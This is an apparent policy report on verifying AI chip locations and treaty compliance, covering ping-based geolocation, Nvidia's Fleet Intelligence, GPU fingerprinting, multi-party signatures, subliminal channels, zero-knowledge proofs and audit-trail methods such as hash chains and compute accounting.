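Some methods estimate the most likely location by comparing reply delays with the network's usual delays. They are easier to fool, because they treat a slow reply as a sign of distance, and anyone can slow a reply down. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which attackers could move a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74% chance of escaping detection. An investigator could use such an estimate to decide where to look, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a government.

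### Slow and missing replies

The average network round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, according to IAPS. The round trip between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away, takes 349 milliseconds. Light could travel to the opposite side of the Earth and back in 133 milliseconds, so a chip that answers after 356 milliseconds could be anywhere on Earth.

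Internet traffic often takes indirect routes, because network companies send it where they have agreements and spare capacity. A message from Moscow to New York might pass through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and travel 11,050 kilometres instead of the direct 7,500 or so. After some experiments with real delays, IAPS suggested that a strict speed-of-light test might fail to confirm nearby chips more than half the time.

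A host can also slow its replies on purpose. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) argues that this could backfire, because a suspiciously wide range of possible locations might itself alert regulators. But the Seoul figures suggest that compliant chips are not always quick on some routes either, which makes a slow reply weaker evidence. A sudden change is probably a better warning. If a chip answered a server in Kuala Lumpur within two milliseconds every week for a year and now takes forty, somebody may have moved it, or the data centre may have changed its internet provider.

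A missing reply is even weaker evidence, since the chip may be broken, switched off, packed in a box or behind a new firewall. If BIS monitored 100,000 chips, 100 of them were smuggled and went silent, and 2% of the others failed to answer in a given month, BIS would have 2,098 silent chips, of which fewer than 5% were smuggled. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes the Chip Security Act, argues that location verification would be unreliable and ineffective at scale. This arithmetic supports the charge of unreliability if BIS treats silence as proof of smuggling. If BIS treats silence as a reason to visit, the list is useful, because inspectors have about 2,000 chips to ask about instead of 100,000.

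Pings are therefore better at proving compliance than at proving a violation. An honest company in Singapore can clear itself with one fast reply to a nearby server. A smuggler in Shenzhen will not volunteer a fast reply to a server in Hong Kong and can keep the chip off the internet, so the accuser will usually have little evidence beyond the missing reply.

A treaty could still make use of missing responses by requiring every declared chip to respond and stating what happens if one doesn't. The IAEA's Board made a finding about North Korea on similar grounds in 1993.

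### From a reply to an accusation

An accuser has to establish five claims before a chip's signed reply can support an accusation against a state. Each can be false even if the one above it is true.

| Claim | Other evidence it needs | How it could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The key answered | Certificates leading to a root key that the audience trusts, and a check for withdrawn ones | Somebody with the root key invented a chip that does not exist |
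| The chip is there | A fast reply to a server whose clock and position the audience trusts; ideally an inspection | Somebody copied the key into another machine |
| Somebody moved the chip there | An earlier record of its position, such as delivery papers, an inspection or a fast reply to a different server | A clerk recorded the wrong serial number, and the chip was always there |
| Somebody used it for something forbidden | Usage records, electricity data, customer contracts or testimony from staff | The chip was a spare and never ran, or it only rendered films |
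| The state knew or ordered it | Orders, budgets, messages or witnesses; records of who owned and guarded the building | A company smuggled the chips and hid them from its own government |

An audience that is 90% sure of each of the five claims, given the ones before it, should be only 59% sure that all five are true. Better signatures would help with the first claim but do almost nothing for the last two.

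Two replies can sometimes expose a copied key. If servers in Kuala Lumpur and Hong Kong, about 2,500 kilometres apart, each send a request in the same second and each receive a reply signed with the same key within two milliseconds, the key must be in two machines. An investigator would not know which machine was the original, but would know not to rely on either.

How many of the claims an accuser must prove depends on the rule it is enforcing. A licensed chip in a forbidden country breaks the licence whatever it is computing, so BIS can usually stop at the third claim when it seeks an administrative penalty. Enforcing a treaty that capped the size of training runs would require evidence for the fourth claim, and the details of that evidence belong in a discussion of audit trails.

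A treaty could make each state responsible for every undeclared chip on its territory, whoever owns it. The accuser would then not need to prove that the government knew about the chip. Without such a clause, the accuser would have to prove knowledge separately, as Britain did in the Corfu Channel case. Governments that doubt their ability to police their own companies would dislike the clause.

### Who can vouch for the delay

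If the United States publishes the Hong Kong log, Brazilian experts can check the chip's signature themselves, but they can't check the delay. The log will show a challenge sent at 12:00:00.000 and a signed reply received at 12:00:00.006. The chip's signature covers the challenge and the chip's own measurements, but not those two times, which the landmark server's operator recorded. The operator could sign the log too, but that would show who wrote it, not whether the times are right. Only people who trust the landmark server therefore have reason to believe the distance calculated from the delay.

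Brazil can't tell how old the chip's reply is either. The Hong Kong server's operators know the reply is recent because the server picked the challenge a moment before sending it. But as far as Brazil can tell, American officials could have picked the challenge two years ago and saved the answer while the chip was still in a warehouse in Texas.

Public random numbers can solve this part of the problem. Some organisations publish a new, unpredictable number every minute or so. If the server builds its challenge from the latest number, Brazil knows that the chip replied after that number appeared. If the server then publishes a hash of the reply straight away, Brazil also knows that the reply existed by the time the hash was published. This dates the reply to within about a minute, but it doesn't show where the chip is. Light can travel nine million kilometres and back in a minute, so the chip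 could be anywhere on Earth.

Brazil would have its own reasons to distrust an American operator. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the BIS rules of November 2026 require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers these countries to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

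The most promising remedy is to have different parties run several landmark servers in the same area. In the earlier example, Brazil was only 56% sure that the hidden data centre existed, because it thought there was a 20% chance that the Americans would forge the evidence. If two operators each had a 20% chance of falsifying a log, and decided independently, the chance that both would do it is 4%, and Brazil should be 86% sure. With three such operators, it should be 97% sure. Independence is probably a reasonable assumption for the United States and India, but not for the United States and Britain.

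Brazil could also run one of the servers itself. It would then not need to trust anyone else about the delay, but India would have to trust Brazil.

The servers can check one another by exchanging pings and all pinging the agreed chip in Singapore, which would probably expose a server with a wrong clock or a false address. The rule for combining their results also matters. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmark servers could shift the estimated location by about 700 kilometres. A safer rule would accept that a chip is near Hong Kong only if every operator there gets a fast reply. That rule would miss more chips, because one broken or hostile server could block a finding, so the parties might settle for fast replies to three operators out of four.

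Money should not be the main obstacle to verifying chip locations. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate that a network would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 each a year. Three separate networks would cost between $7.5 million and $37.5 million a year, while a single smuggling case has involved $160 million of chips. Operators could save money by renting servers. A demonstration with Nvidia H100s used servers that Google provides to cloud customers, but anyone relying on the delays measured with those servers would also have to trust Google, an American company.

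Independent servers do not prevent forged signatures. Someone with the maker's root key could create valid certificates for a laptop in Hong Kong, and three honest server operators would then record fast replies that appear to come from a chip that does not exist.

### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the largest monitoring system of this kind known to be in use, though its main purpose is to help customers look after their machines. Customers install a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains GPUs. According to Nvidia, the agent streams readings on power, temperature, errors and how busy the chips are to the company's cloud service. Customers see the results on a dashboard and can get a warning when a chip starts to fail. Nvidia has published the agent's code, so outsiders can see what it collects.

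Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent seems to collect rather little about location. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the details that the agent records about each machine, including the serial number of each GPU, the versions of its software and the server's public IP address, which identifies its connection to the internet. The list has no field for country, coordinates or ping times. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, machines appear as "Unassigned" until the customer sorts them into groups called compute zones, so the site labels come from the customer.

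An IP address usually suggests a country, but a company can route its traffic through a computer in another one. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool also uses communication delays to judge where chips are. If so, the tool would be much closer to ping-based verification. Nvidia does not explain in its November announcement how the tool establishes a chip's location.

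The evidence of identity is stronger. Once a day, or on demand, the agent collects measurements that a GPU has signed with a key whose certificates lead to Nvidia's root. It sends them to a separate Nvidia service, which compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. Nvidia offers this check only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100s and H200s that Hsu's network dealt in, but does not attest it. This seems to be a limit of the service rather than the chips, since the demonstration using Google's servers relied on signed replies from H100s.

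BIS can probably rely on a pass or fail result from Nvidia because it regulates the company. With only that result, Brazil would have to trust Nvidia, which both made the chips and ran the check. Brazil's experts would do better with the signed measurements and the challenge that produced them, which they could test without asking Nvidia for a verdict.

In December 2025 Nvidia said that the service was optional and that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that by early November 2026 the company was requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. The requirement Nvidia announced on 30 November applies beyond that region.

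Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement, named the chip models it covers, or explained what will happen to companies that refuse. Nvidia has also not said whether BIS will receive any of the data outside an audit.

Sellers have a good reason to cooperate. Richard Rudometkin, the head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that if a promise to install the tool helped get its orders approved, "by all means, we're going to do it". A dishonest customer could make the same promise, enrol the GPUs it kept and leave out the ones it sold on. Comparing the serial numbers in Fleet Intelligence with those Nvidia shipped would show which GPUs were missing. If a customer bought 2,000 GPUs and enrolled 1,700, BIS would have a lead on the other 300.

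### Recognising a chip without its key

Someone with physical access to a chip can compromise its keys. Tee and Happel (2026) propose getting around this in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* by recognising each chip from the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves behind.

A GPU contains many processors that work at the same time. In one test, they race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies slightly from one GPU to another. The server sends a number called a seed, which sets which threads take part and how long each one waits, so the same chip gives a different pattern for each seed. Before the chips go on sale, somebody runs the test on each one with many seeds and records the results. Later, the server sends a seed it has not used before and compares the chip's result with the record.

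Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s from a cloud service and ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. They treated eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. A single run matched correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing. When they used the better match from two runs, they got every one right, and the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval was 98.5%.

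These are good results for a first attempt, but 24 chips is a very small sample. At an error rate of 1.2%, testing each of the 100,000 GPUs in Fleet Intelligence once would produce 1,200 false alarms. Tee and Happel also leave open whether a fingerprint stays the same after transport, temperature changes or loss of power, and every exported chip will have been through at least some of these.

The timing is a bigger problem for location. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, but a landmark server needs to measure milliseconds. Running the test 1% faster would save a cheat 29 milliseconds, enough time for light to travel another 4,350 kilometres each way. Tee and Happel acknowledge that faster or simulated runs could defeat the method, and propose developing many different tests so that a cheat can't prepare for all of them. For now, a fingerprint is much better evidence of which chip ran the test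 than of where the chip was.

Other measurable quirks identify only a chip's model, not the individual chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small differences in how GPU models round numbers. Chips of the same model round the same way, so a test like that could catch a laptop passed off as an H200, but not one H200 swapped for another.

Fingerprints also have a weakness that digital signatures avoid. Anyone who holds the recorded answers can produce a correct one without the chip, just as an inspector who shares a secret key with a chip can make its tags. If the United States kept the only record, a matching fingerprint might satisfy American officials, but China could say they had copied the answer from their own files. Brazil would need its own seeds and would have to record each chip's answers before the chip left the factory and keep them secret from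 the United States and China.

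## Evidence that neither side could have forged

If Brazil kept its own secret record of each chip's answers, it could recognise the chips, but India would have to trust Brazil. Weapons scientists at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States worked on a very similar problem in the early 1970s, while designing unattended seismic stations to check a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. The stations would sit in boreholes on Soviet territory and send their readings to the United States. Each government would distrust the other's equipment and have a reason to lie about the readings.

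### A sensor in a rival's ground

*A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (1987), by the Sandia mathematician Gustavus Simmons, explains what each side needed. The Soviet Union, as host, had to be able to read every message so that the United States could not use the stations to send home information the treaty did not allow. The United States, as monitor, had to know that nobody had replaced the record of an explosion with one that showed no explosion. And if the dispute reached the United Nations, an outsider had to be able to tell whether the readings were genuine.

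In 1972, before anyone had published a public-key signature, Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise. The station would send its readings unencrypted, along with a short tag computed from the readings and a secret key. Soviet officials could read the data immediately. Once the Americans gave them the key, they could also recompute the tag and confirm that nothing was hidden in it. The station would use a new key for each block of data, so an old key would not help anyone forge the next block.

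Both governments could accept this, but it would not have helped the United Nations, because the Americans had the key from the start and could have written the tags themselves. In *Authentication codes that permit arbitration*, Simmons notes that the victim of such a deception would know about it but could not "prove" it to a third party.

Digital signatures were a big improvement. The Americans could put a secret signing key in the borehole, in a package that erased the key if anyone opened it, and give everyone the public key. Soviet officials could then check each message before it left the country but could not forge one.

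But the Americans would have made the signing key and could have kept a copy. Simmons thought this was acceptable if the United States only wanted to satisfy itself before acting alone, as it did in 1962 when it resumed atmospheric testing after the Soviet Union broke a moratorium. If the United States wanted to convince the United Nations or NATO, the host could call any incriminating message a forgery, and the Americans could not prove otherwise. Evidence for export enforcement and evidence for a treaty differ in much the same way.

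Simmons proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and an arbiter each build a signing machine, with a secret key that only its builder knew. The readings would pass through all three machines, and everyone would have all three public keys. He had considered combining the three secrets into a single key, but the governments would have had to trust the equipment that combined them. Separate machines could even use different formulas. A forger would need all three secret keys. If the Soviet Union published its secret key and said that anyone could now have signed the message, the other two signatures would still be valid.

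In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons called this "a complete technical solution". That seems too strong, because he assumed that the seismometer was accurate and that cheats would only tamper with its data. If someone had muffled the seismometer, three machines would have signed a false reading. With AI chips, governments would also dispute the sensor, since the chip produces the replies.

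### Two signatures out of three

Any one of the three parties could stop Simmons's system. If the Soviet machine broke down the day before a nuclear test, nobody would have a fully signed record of the explosion. A treaty could avoid this by accepting any two of the three signatures.

Suppose a Chinese data centre has declared 1,000 AI chips, and the United States, China and a neutral body have each installed a signing machine there. Every morning each machine challenges the chips, checks their replies and signs a record of how many answered. On 1 June all three machines sign a record of 1,000 replies. On 2 June only 700 chips reply, and the Chinese machine signs nothing. The American and neutral machines sign a record of 700, which is valid under the treaty. China could not call this record an American forgery without also accusing the neutral body.

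The Americans could not invent the shortage alone. If they signed a record showing that 700 chips had responded on a day when all 1,000 had, the other two machines would sign a record showing 1,000.

Brazil was only 56% sure of the earlier accusation because it thought there was a 20% chance that the Americans would forge the evidence. If it thinks the neutral body would go along with a forgery one time in ten, the chance of a forged record falls to 2%, and Brazil should be 93% sure.

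If a treaty requires signatures from *k* of *n* parties, *k* parties must collude to forge a record, and *n* − *k* + 1 must refuse to sign in order to block one.

| Signatures required | Parties needed to forge a record | Parties needed to block one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |

The last two numbers in each row add up to one more than the number of keys, so with three keys, making forgery harder also makes refusal more effective. Adding keyholders can strengthen protection against both, but only if the new ones are really independent.

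Any two of the parties could still collude to falsify the record. The United States and the neutral body could invent a violation. China and the neutral body could certify that 1,000 chips had answered when only 700 had, and the Americans would know the truth from their own machine but be unable to prove it. The United States and China could also agree on a false record to deceive everyone else. The neutral body would be the most attractive target for bribery and hacking, because either rival could falsify the record by compromising it.

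If the neutral machine lost power, the American and Chinese machines would have to agree, so China could still refuse to sign and block the record until somebody repaired the neutral machine. Having the machines sign every day would help, because China would have signed most records before anyone knew which ones mattered.

The signing machines cover only the site where they are installed. They could show that 300 declared chips had stopped responding, but not where the chips had gone, and they would reveal nothing about a data centre that China had never declared.

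The parties could also split a single key into shares so that any two of them can use it. Suppose the key is 7 and numbers wrap around as on a clock numbered 0 to 10. Someone picks a random step, say 4, and adds it repeatedly to 7. The first party gets 0 (from 11), the second gets 4 (from 15) and the third gets 8 (from 19). The second and third parties can subtract 4 from 8 to find the step, then count back two steps from 4 to reach 7. One share alone fits all eleven possible keys equally well.

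In a threshold signature, each party uses its share of the key to compute part of the signature, so nobody has to reassemble the key. Three separate keys are probably better for the daily records, because everyone can see which two parties signed. A split key would be more useful for a chip maker's root key, because the software that checks certificates already expects a single root signature.

### What a signature can hide

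China might also worry that an American chip's signatures carried hidden information along with the reply. Simmons identified this possibility while working on treaty verification and called it a subliminal channel. It exists because signature formulas often allow many valid signatures for the same message, so the choice of signature can carry information.

In one such formula, which Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, took as an example, the signer chooses a random number *r* each time and publishes two numbers, *x* and *y*, as the signature. They satisfy the equation:

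message = secret key × *x* + *r* × *y*

where both sides leave the same remainder when divided by a fixed number. Suppose that number is 22, the secret key is 7, the message is 9 and the signature is 10 and 9. The right-hand side is 70 + 9*r*, and *r* = 3 makes it 97, which leaves a remainder of 9. Anyone who knows the secret key can therefore work out *r*. If the signer chose 3 because it meant something, rather than at random, the signature has delivered a secret message and still passes the host's check.

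According to ScienceBlogs (2018), Simmons first noticed the problem in a plan to let the Soviet Union count American missiles. The United States would have moved 100 missiles among 1,000 silos so that Soviet planners never knew which silos to attack. A sensor in each silo would have reported, through a Soviet-designed cryptographic module, whether the silo held a missile. Simmons realised that the module could also send hidden information about which silo it was in. Ten bits would have been enough, since they can distinguish 1,024 silos.

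Simmons wrote his account about twenty years later, and ScienceBlogs reports that a reader doubted that SALT II, the agreement he named, involved any such reduction. *A New Family of Authentication Protocols*, by Anderson, Bergadano and colleagues, describes a planned SALT II system that would have encrypted messages twice, first with a Soviet device and then with an American one. Each side would have released its keys after everyone had logged the messages. The government never carried out the missile plan, apparently because it cost too much.

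If *r* is 256 bits long, each signature can carry 32 hidden bytes. A hundred thousand AI chips that each replied once an hour could leak 77 megabytes a day to someone who knew their keys. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte AI model would take about 36 years, but a password or a short description of a training method would fit in a few replies.

The simplest remedy is a formula that allows only one valid signature per message. In the earlier example with the numbers 3 and 33, only 16 was a valid signature for the message "4", so the signer had no choice. *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) proposes another remedy, in which the host acts as an "active warden". The host's equipment would sit on the line and multiply the chip's numbers by random ones of its own, in a way that still convinces the monitor. The chip could then no longer control what the monitor received.

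Desmedt acknowledged that a device could hide information in the timing or strength of its signal, which needs a separate fix. A chip could also send one bit by breaking off the exchange, but the host would notice.

### Proofs that convince only their recipient

Desmedt's first scheme produces no lasting signature. The monitor checks that a message is authentic by asking random questions, and the proof loses its value once the exchange is over. Desmedt built the scheme from a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that somebody knows a secret without revealing it.

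A simple version works with squares. Suppose 77 and 23 are public, and the chip's secret is 10, whose square, 100, leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The chip picks a random number, say 6, and sends its square, 36. The inspector then tosses a coin.

- If it lands heads, the chip reveals 6, and the inspector checks that 6 squared is 36.
- If it lands tails, the chip reveals 6 × 10 = 60. The inspector checks that 60 squared leaves the same remainder as 36 × 23. Both leave 58.

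Someone without the secret can prepare for heads or for tails, but not for both, and so will fail half the time. After twenty rounds, the chance of bluffing successfully is about one in a million. (Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, because with 77 anyone could find the secret by trial and error.)

The inspector is convinced because the chip could not have predicted the coin tosses. A recording of the exchange would convince nobody else, since the inspector could have faked it without the chip. To fake a tails round, the inspector decides on tails first, picks 4 as the answer and works backwards to an opening number of 71. The check passes because 71 × 23 is 1,633, which leaves a remainder of 16, the square of 4. Nobody could distinguish the fake round from a genuine one.

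A designated-verifier proof has the same effect without the conversation. China could send Brazil a proof of the statement "either this training run stayed under the limit, or I know Brazil's secret key". Brazil knows it has kept its key secret, so it concludes that the run stayed under the limit. India can check the proof but learns nothing about the run, because Brazil could have produced the proof with its own key.

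These proofs would suit routine inspections. China might be willing to prove claims about a training run to an American inspector if the inspector could not then publish anything useful to Chinese companies' competitors. Several governments could each contribute to the coin tosses in an interactive proof, and each would be convinced.

A private proof would not convince governments that took no part in the inspection, so it would be useless for a public accusation. If an inspector found a violation this way, the United States would know about it but would still have to ask Brazil, for example, to take its word. Asking China for a signature afterwards would not help, since China would have every reason to refuse. A treaty that relied on private proofs for daily checks would therefore also need the host to keep signed records from the beginning, even if the host kept their contents confidential.

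### Who controls an AI chip's keys

Nvidia holds the root key for its chips and is subject to American law, so foreign governments have some reason to wonder what the company could be ordered to do. In 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a dead attacker's iPhone by writing special software and signing it with Apple's key. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. The US government would have the same worry about what the Chinese government could order Chinese chipmakers to do.

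Splitting the root key among American, Chinese and neutral keyholders would stop Nvidia from certifying a chip that did not exist, provided that an independent party counted the chips leaving the factory. It would not help with the millions of GPUs that Nvidia has already certified using a root key that it alone controls.

It would also leave two other ways to cheat. Chip makers sign their chips' software and publish the values that a checker should expect from genuine software. An American agency that controlled both could make a real chip send false replies that passed every test. The agency could also have changed the chip's design so that the chip leaked its secret key. Joint control would therefore also have to cover software updates and, in some form, the hardware.

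### An open design

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose using a device as the inspector, because they think it would be extremely difficult to find one that all the major powers trusted. In their flexHEG design, a guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, and a sealed enclosure holds both. The processor can see everything that enters and leaves the chip. It could sign a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, without revealing the exact amount. Tampering with the enclosure erases the secret keys. Engineers would publish the whole design so that any government could examine it, and a group of states could jointly control the rules the device enforces.

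A published design does not show what a factory made, and the design itself might contain a weakness that only its author knew about. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival governments might have to design the device together and justify each choice to one another.

They also propose that inspectors closely examine a random sample of the finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance that inspectors would pick at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. For 100 compromised devices it is under 10%, and the inspectors would still have to recognise the flaw. A hundred devices could not train a large model in secret, but Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need only one compromised device to steal a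 model.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their proposal is feasible, although they expect early versions to compromise on security.

### A factory that others can check

Governments could also try to verify how a chip was made. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ways an attacker could interfere with a chip between design and manufacture, and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips. Neutral authorities would carry out the checks, and factories would share data in forms that protect their trade secrets.

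Some sabotage is almost invisible. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, researchers have altered chips by changing only the impurities that control how transistors behave. This leaves the circuit layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would probably miss it. The draft also quotes a review of three decades of work on electronics for nuclear inspections, which found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

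Taiwan is also very unlikely to admit Chinese officials to TSMC's most valuable factories, because China claims Taiwan as its territory. A neutral authority might be more acceptable, but China would have to trust it.

### No chip that both sides trust

The working draft recommends that rival nations each bring their own machines into the host's data centre instead of seeking a chip that both trust. Both sets of machines would receive the same records, repeat a random sample of the computations and compare results. They would release a result only if they agreed, and each side would monitor what the other's machines sent out.

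The two governments would need to jointly inspect only very simple parts, such as fibre splitters, which copy a light signal by joining strands of glass. Either side could take one away and cut it open. The draft says engineers could build the system from existing components and install it around chips already in use, though guards and cameras would have to watch the equipment continuously.

The host could program its machines to disagree whenever the result was embarrassing. The draft would treat a disagreement as grounds for an investigation but does not settle what that would involve. A disagreement might also be an accident, since a software bug or a cosmic ray can change a result. Governments could not excuse every mismatch without letting cheats pass off violations as faults, but the treaty would soon collapse if they treated every one as a violation. The draft recommends testing the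 system beforehand to find out how often it fails when nobody is cheating.

The machines could also leak information through deliberate failures, since each failure sends one bit. Under the draft, the parties would agree on a maximum number of faults before installation.

If the machines agree, Brazil has excellent evidence, because the United States and China would have had to collude to falsify it. If the machines disagree, Brazil has two contradictory accounts and no way to choose between them. A third machine from a neutral body could break the tie, and the parties would then be back to requiring two signatures out of three.

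Aarne and Petrie consider a similar arrangement inside a flexHEG device. Two security processors from rival blocs would handle everything in parallel, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. This might raise the cost of the security hardware from about 5% of the chip's price to 10%. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs. One solution is to put an enclosure made by one bloc inside one made by the other.

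Duplicate machines look like the better choice for a treaty in the next few years, because they can monitor chips that companies already own. An open design would require a new generation of chips and years of joint engineering, but it could eventually need fewer guards.

### How long a signature has to last

The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests lasted from 1976 to 1990, and scholars were still arguing about yellow rain in 2008. Evidence for an AI treaty might have to hold up for as long. A large quantum computer could forge most digital signatures in use today, because it could work out the secret key from the public one. If such a machine existed in 2036, China could say that the Americans had used it to forge a signature dated 2027.

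The parties could protect old signatures by publishing a hash of each signed record on the day they made it. A record forged in 2036 and dated 2027 would have no matching hash from 2027. Quantum computers are a much smaller threat to hashes than to today's signatures.

Anderson and colleagues showed in the 1990s that hashes and a public record of dates could replace most signatures. Each message includes the hash of a secret codeword. To authenticate the next message, the sender publishes a single hash of that message and the codeword combined, then reveals both. An impostor learns the codeword only after that hash has been published, which is too late to use it, so the method needs a trustworthy public record of when each hash appeared.

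NIST, the American standards agency, has approved signature algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, and in November 2024 it published a draft report on the transition to them. The security of its main algorithm, ML-DSA, relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

A treaty should still allow for the possibility that a signature scheme will be broken. *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) describes how the agency chose nine more signature candidates in May, drawn from four branches of mathematics, in case of a breakthrough on the lattice problems behind ML-DSA.

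Governments could reduce this risk by signing each record with two unrelated formulas, so that a forger would have to break both. For root keys, which sign very few certificates, they could use SLH-DSA, an approved formula that depends only on hashes. In April 2026, NIST published a draft that adds versions for keys that sign a limited number of messages.

Chips already in data centres may not be able to switch to newer signature formulas, because their makers fixed the keys at the factory. The signing machines around them could add newer signatures to the chips' replies each day. Those replies would then remain usable as evidence even if someone later broke the chips' own keys.

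## Audit trails: showing that a record is complete and unaltered

Signatures from rival governments would make a daily record very hard to forge, but they cover only what someone recorded. A treaty that limits training runs also needs records of what the chips computed, and the host writes most of those.

To be persuasive evidence, a record most needs to be authentic, unaltered and complete. Suppose a Chinese data centre's log for June lists 40 training jobs. A signature can show that the log is authentic, and a hash can show that nobody has altered it. Both checks would still pass if the operators had run a forty-first job and never logged it, so neither shows that the log is complete.

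A prosecutor can often build a case from incomplete records. Proof that a reseller knowingly sent one crate of H100s to Shenzhen is enough, even if nine other crates are never discovered. A treaty monitor usually has to show that something did not happen, for example that no training run in the country exceeded the limit, and a genuine log of one small run is almost no evidence of that.

No one can establish from a log alone that it is complete. The monitor needs an outside total to compare it with, such as the hours the chips could have run, the traffic that crossed the building's boundary or the number of chips that left the factory.

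### Chaining the entries together

A hash chain exposes changes to a log. The host computes each new hash from the latest entry and the previous hash, so every hash depends on all earlier entries.

A toy formula shows how altering one entry changes the values that follow. Each day's value is calculated by adding that day's entry to the previous value, squaring the sum, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose a data centre logs 12, 30, 9 and 15 training jobs on four days, and the chain starts at 0. On day 1, 12 squared is 144, which leaves 47. On day 2, 47 + 30 is 77, whose square is 5,929, which leaves 12. If somebody later changes the 30 to 20, the day 2 value becomes 27, and the day 4 value changes from 65 to 75.

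| Day | Jobs logged | Chain value | Jobs after tampering | Chain value after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 47 | 12 | 47 |
| 2 | 30 | 12 | 20 | 27 |
| 3 | 9 | 53 | 9 | 35 |
| 4 | 15 | 65 | 15 | 75 |

Only one entry changed, but every value from day 2 onwards is different. A monitor that had kept just the final 65 would know that somebody had altered the log. (The toy formula is easy to beat. Changing the 30 to 70 also leaves 12, so the later values would still match. Nobody knows how to find such a coincidence for SHA-256.)

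The host can always recompute the whole chain after tampering, so the chain is useful only if an outside party already holds one of the original values. A host that gives that party its latest value every evening can rewrite at most one day of records, while one that does so monthly can rewrite up to a month. If the host hands over nothing until another state accuses it, it can rewrite the entire log first, and the hash will reveal only changes made after that.

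The monitor should not be the only one to receive the hashes. If only the United States held a hash, American officials could replace it with another and accuse China of tampering. China could protect itself by sending each hash to a neutral body and several governments at the same time, and keeping their signed receipts. Sending the hashes widely carries little risk, because they reveal nothing useful about the jobs if the host mixes in random characters before hashing.

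A variant called a Merkle tree lets the host reveal one record without revealing the others. The host hashes each record, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. To show that one record belongs to a set of a million, the host discloses that record and about 20 hashes, and the monitor recomputes the root from them.

### Counting chip-hours

A monitor can look for missing jobs by comparing the log with the work the chips could have done. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting. The host keeps a register of what its chips did, the monitor checks that the register is accurate, and the host then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

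A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. A training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million. If the host can document 99% of its hours each month, the unexplained 720,000 are about a tenth of what the run needs. A developer can pause a training run and resume it later, so ten months of such gaps would be enough for the whole run. The monitor would have to add up the gaps over years, and an honest host would also accumulate some from idle and broken chips.

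A host could also overstate the chip time in its register. If it claimed that a job took 1,000 chip-hours when an efficient version takes 800, it could use the other 200 for something else. To catch this, the monitor has to know how fast the job should run. Baker and colleagues suggest checking declared work against a total estimated from power meters, but they list predicting a job's ideal speed and power use among the unsolved research problems.

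Scher and Thiergart expect treaty violators to spread a training run over many smaller sites, perhaps with 5,000 chips each. Accounting that covered only the biggest data centres would therefore miss the most likely violations.

### Recording what crosses the boundary

Compute accounting starts from the host's own register. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the working draft that recommends duplicate machines, proposes a five-stage design that starts instead from network taps, which copy the traffic passing through a cable.

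1. **Capture.** Taps sit on every cable between a group of AI chips and the outside world. They copy everything, including customers' questions, the model's answers, file transfers and maintenance traffic.
2. **Commitment.** Each tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets and sends the monitor only the hashes. The host sees the same hashes through a fibre splitter and can confirm that nothing else left. It keeps the traffic itself and writes an index, which might state that a certain range of hashes is one customer's answer.
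3. **Challenge.** Weeks or months later, the monitor picks some hashes at random and sends its choice in through a one-way link.
4. **Examination.** The host feeds the matching traffic into a sealed environment inside its own data centre. At least three sets of machines, one trusted by the host, one by the monitor and one by a third party, recompute the hashes, re-run the AI's work and check it against the treaty's rules.
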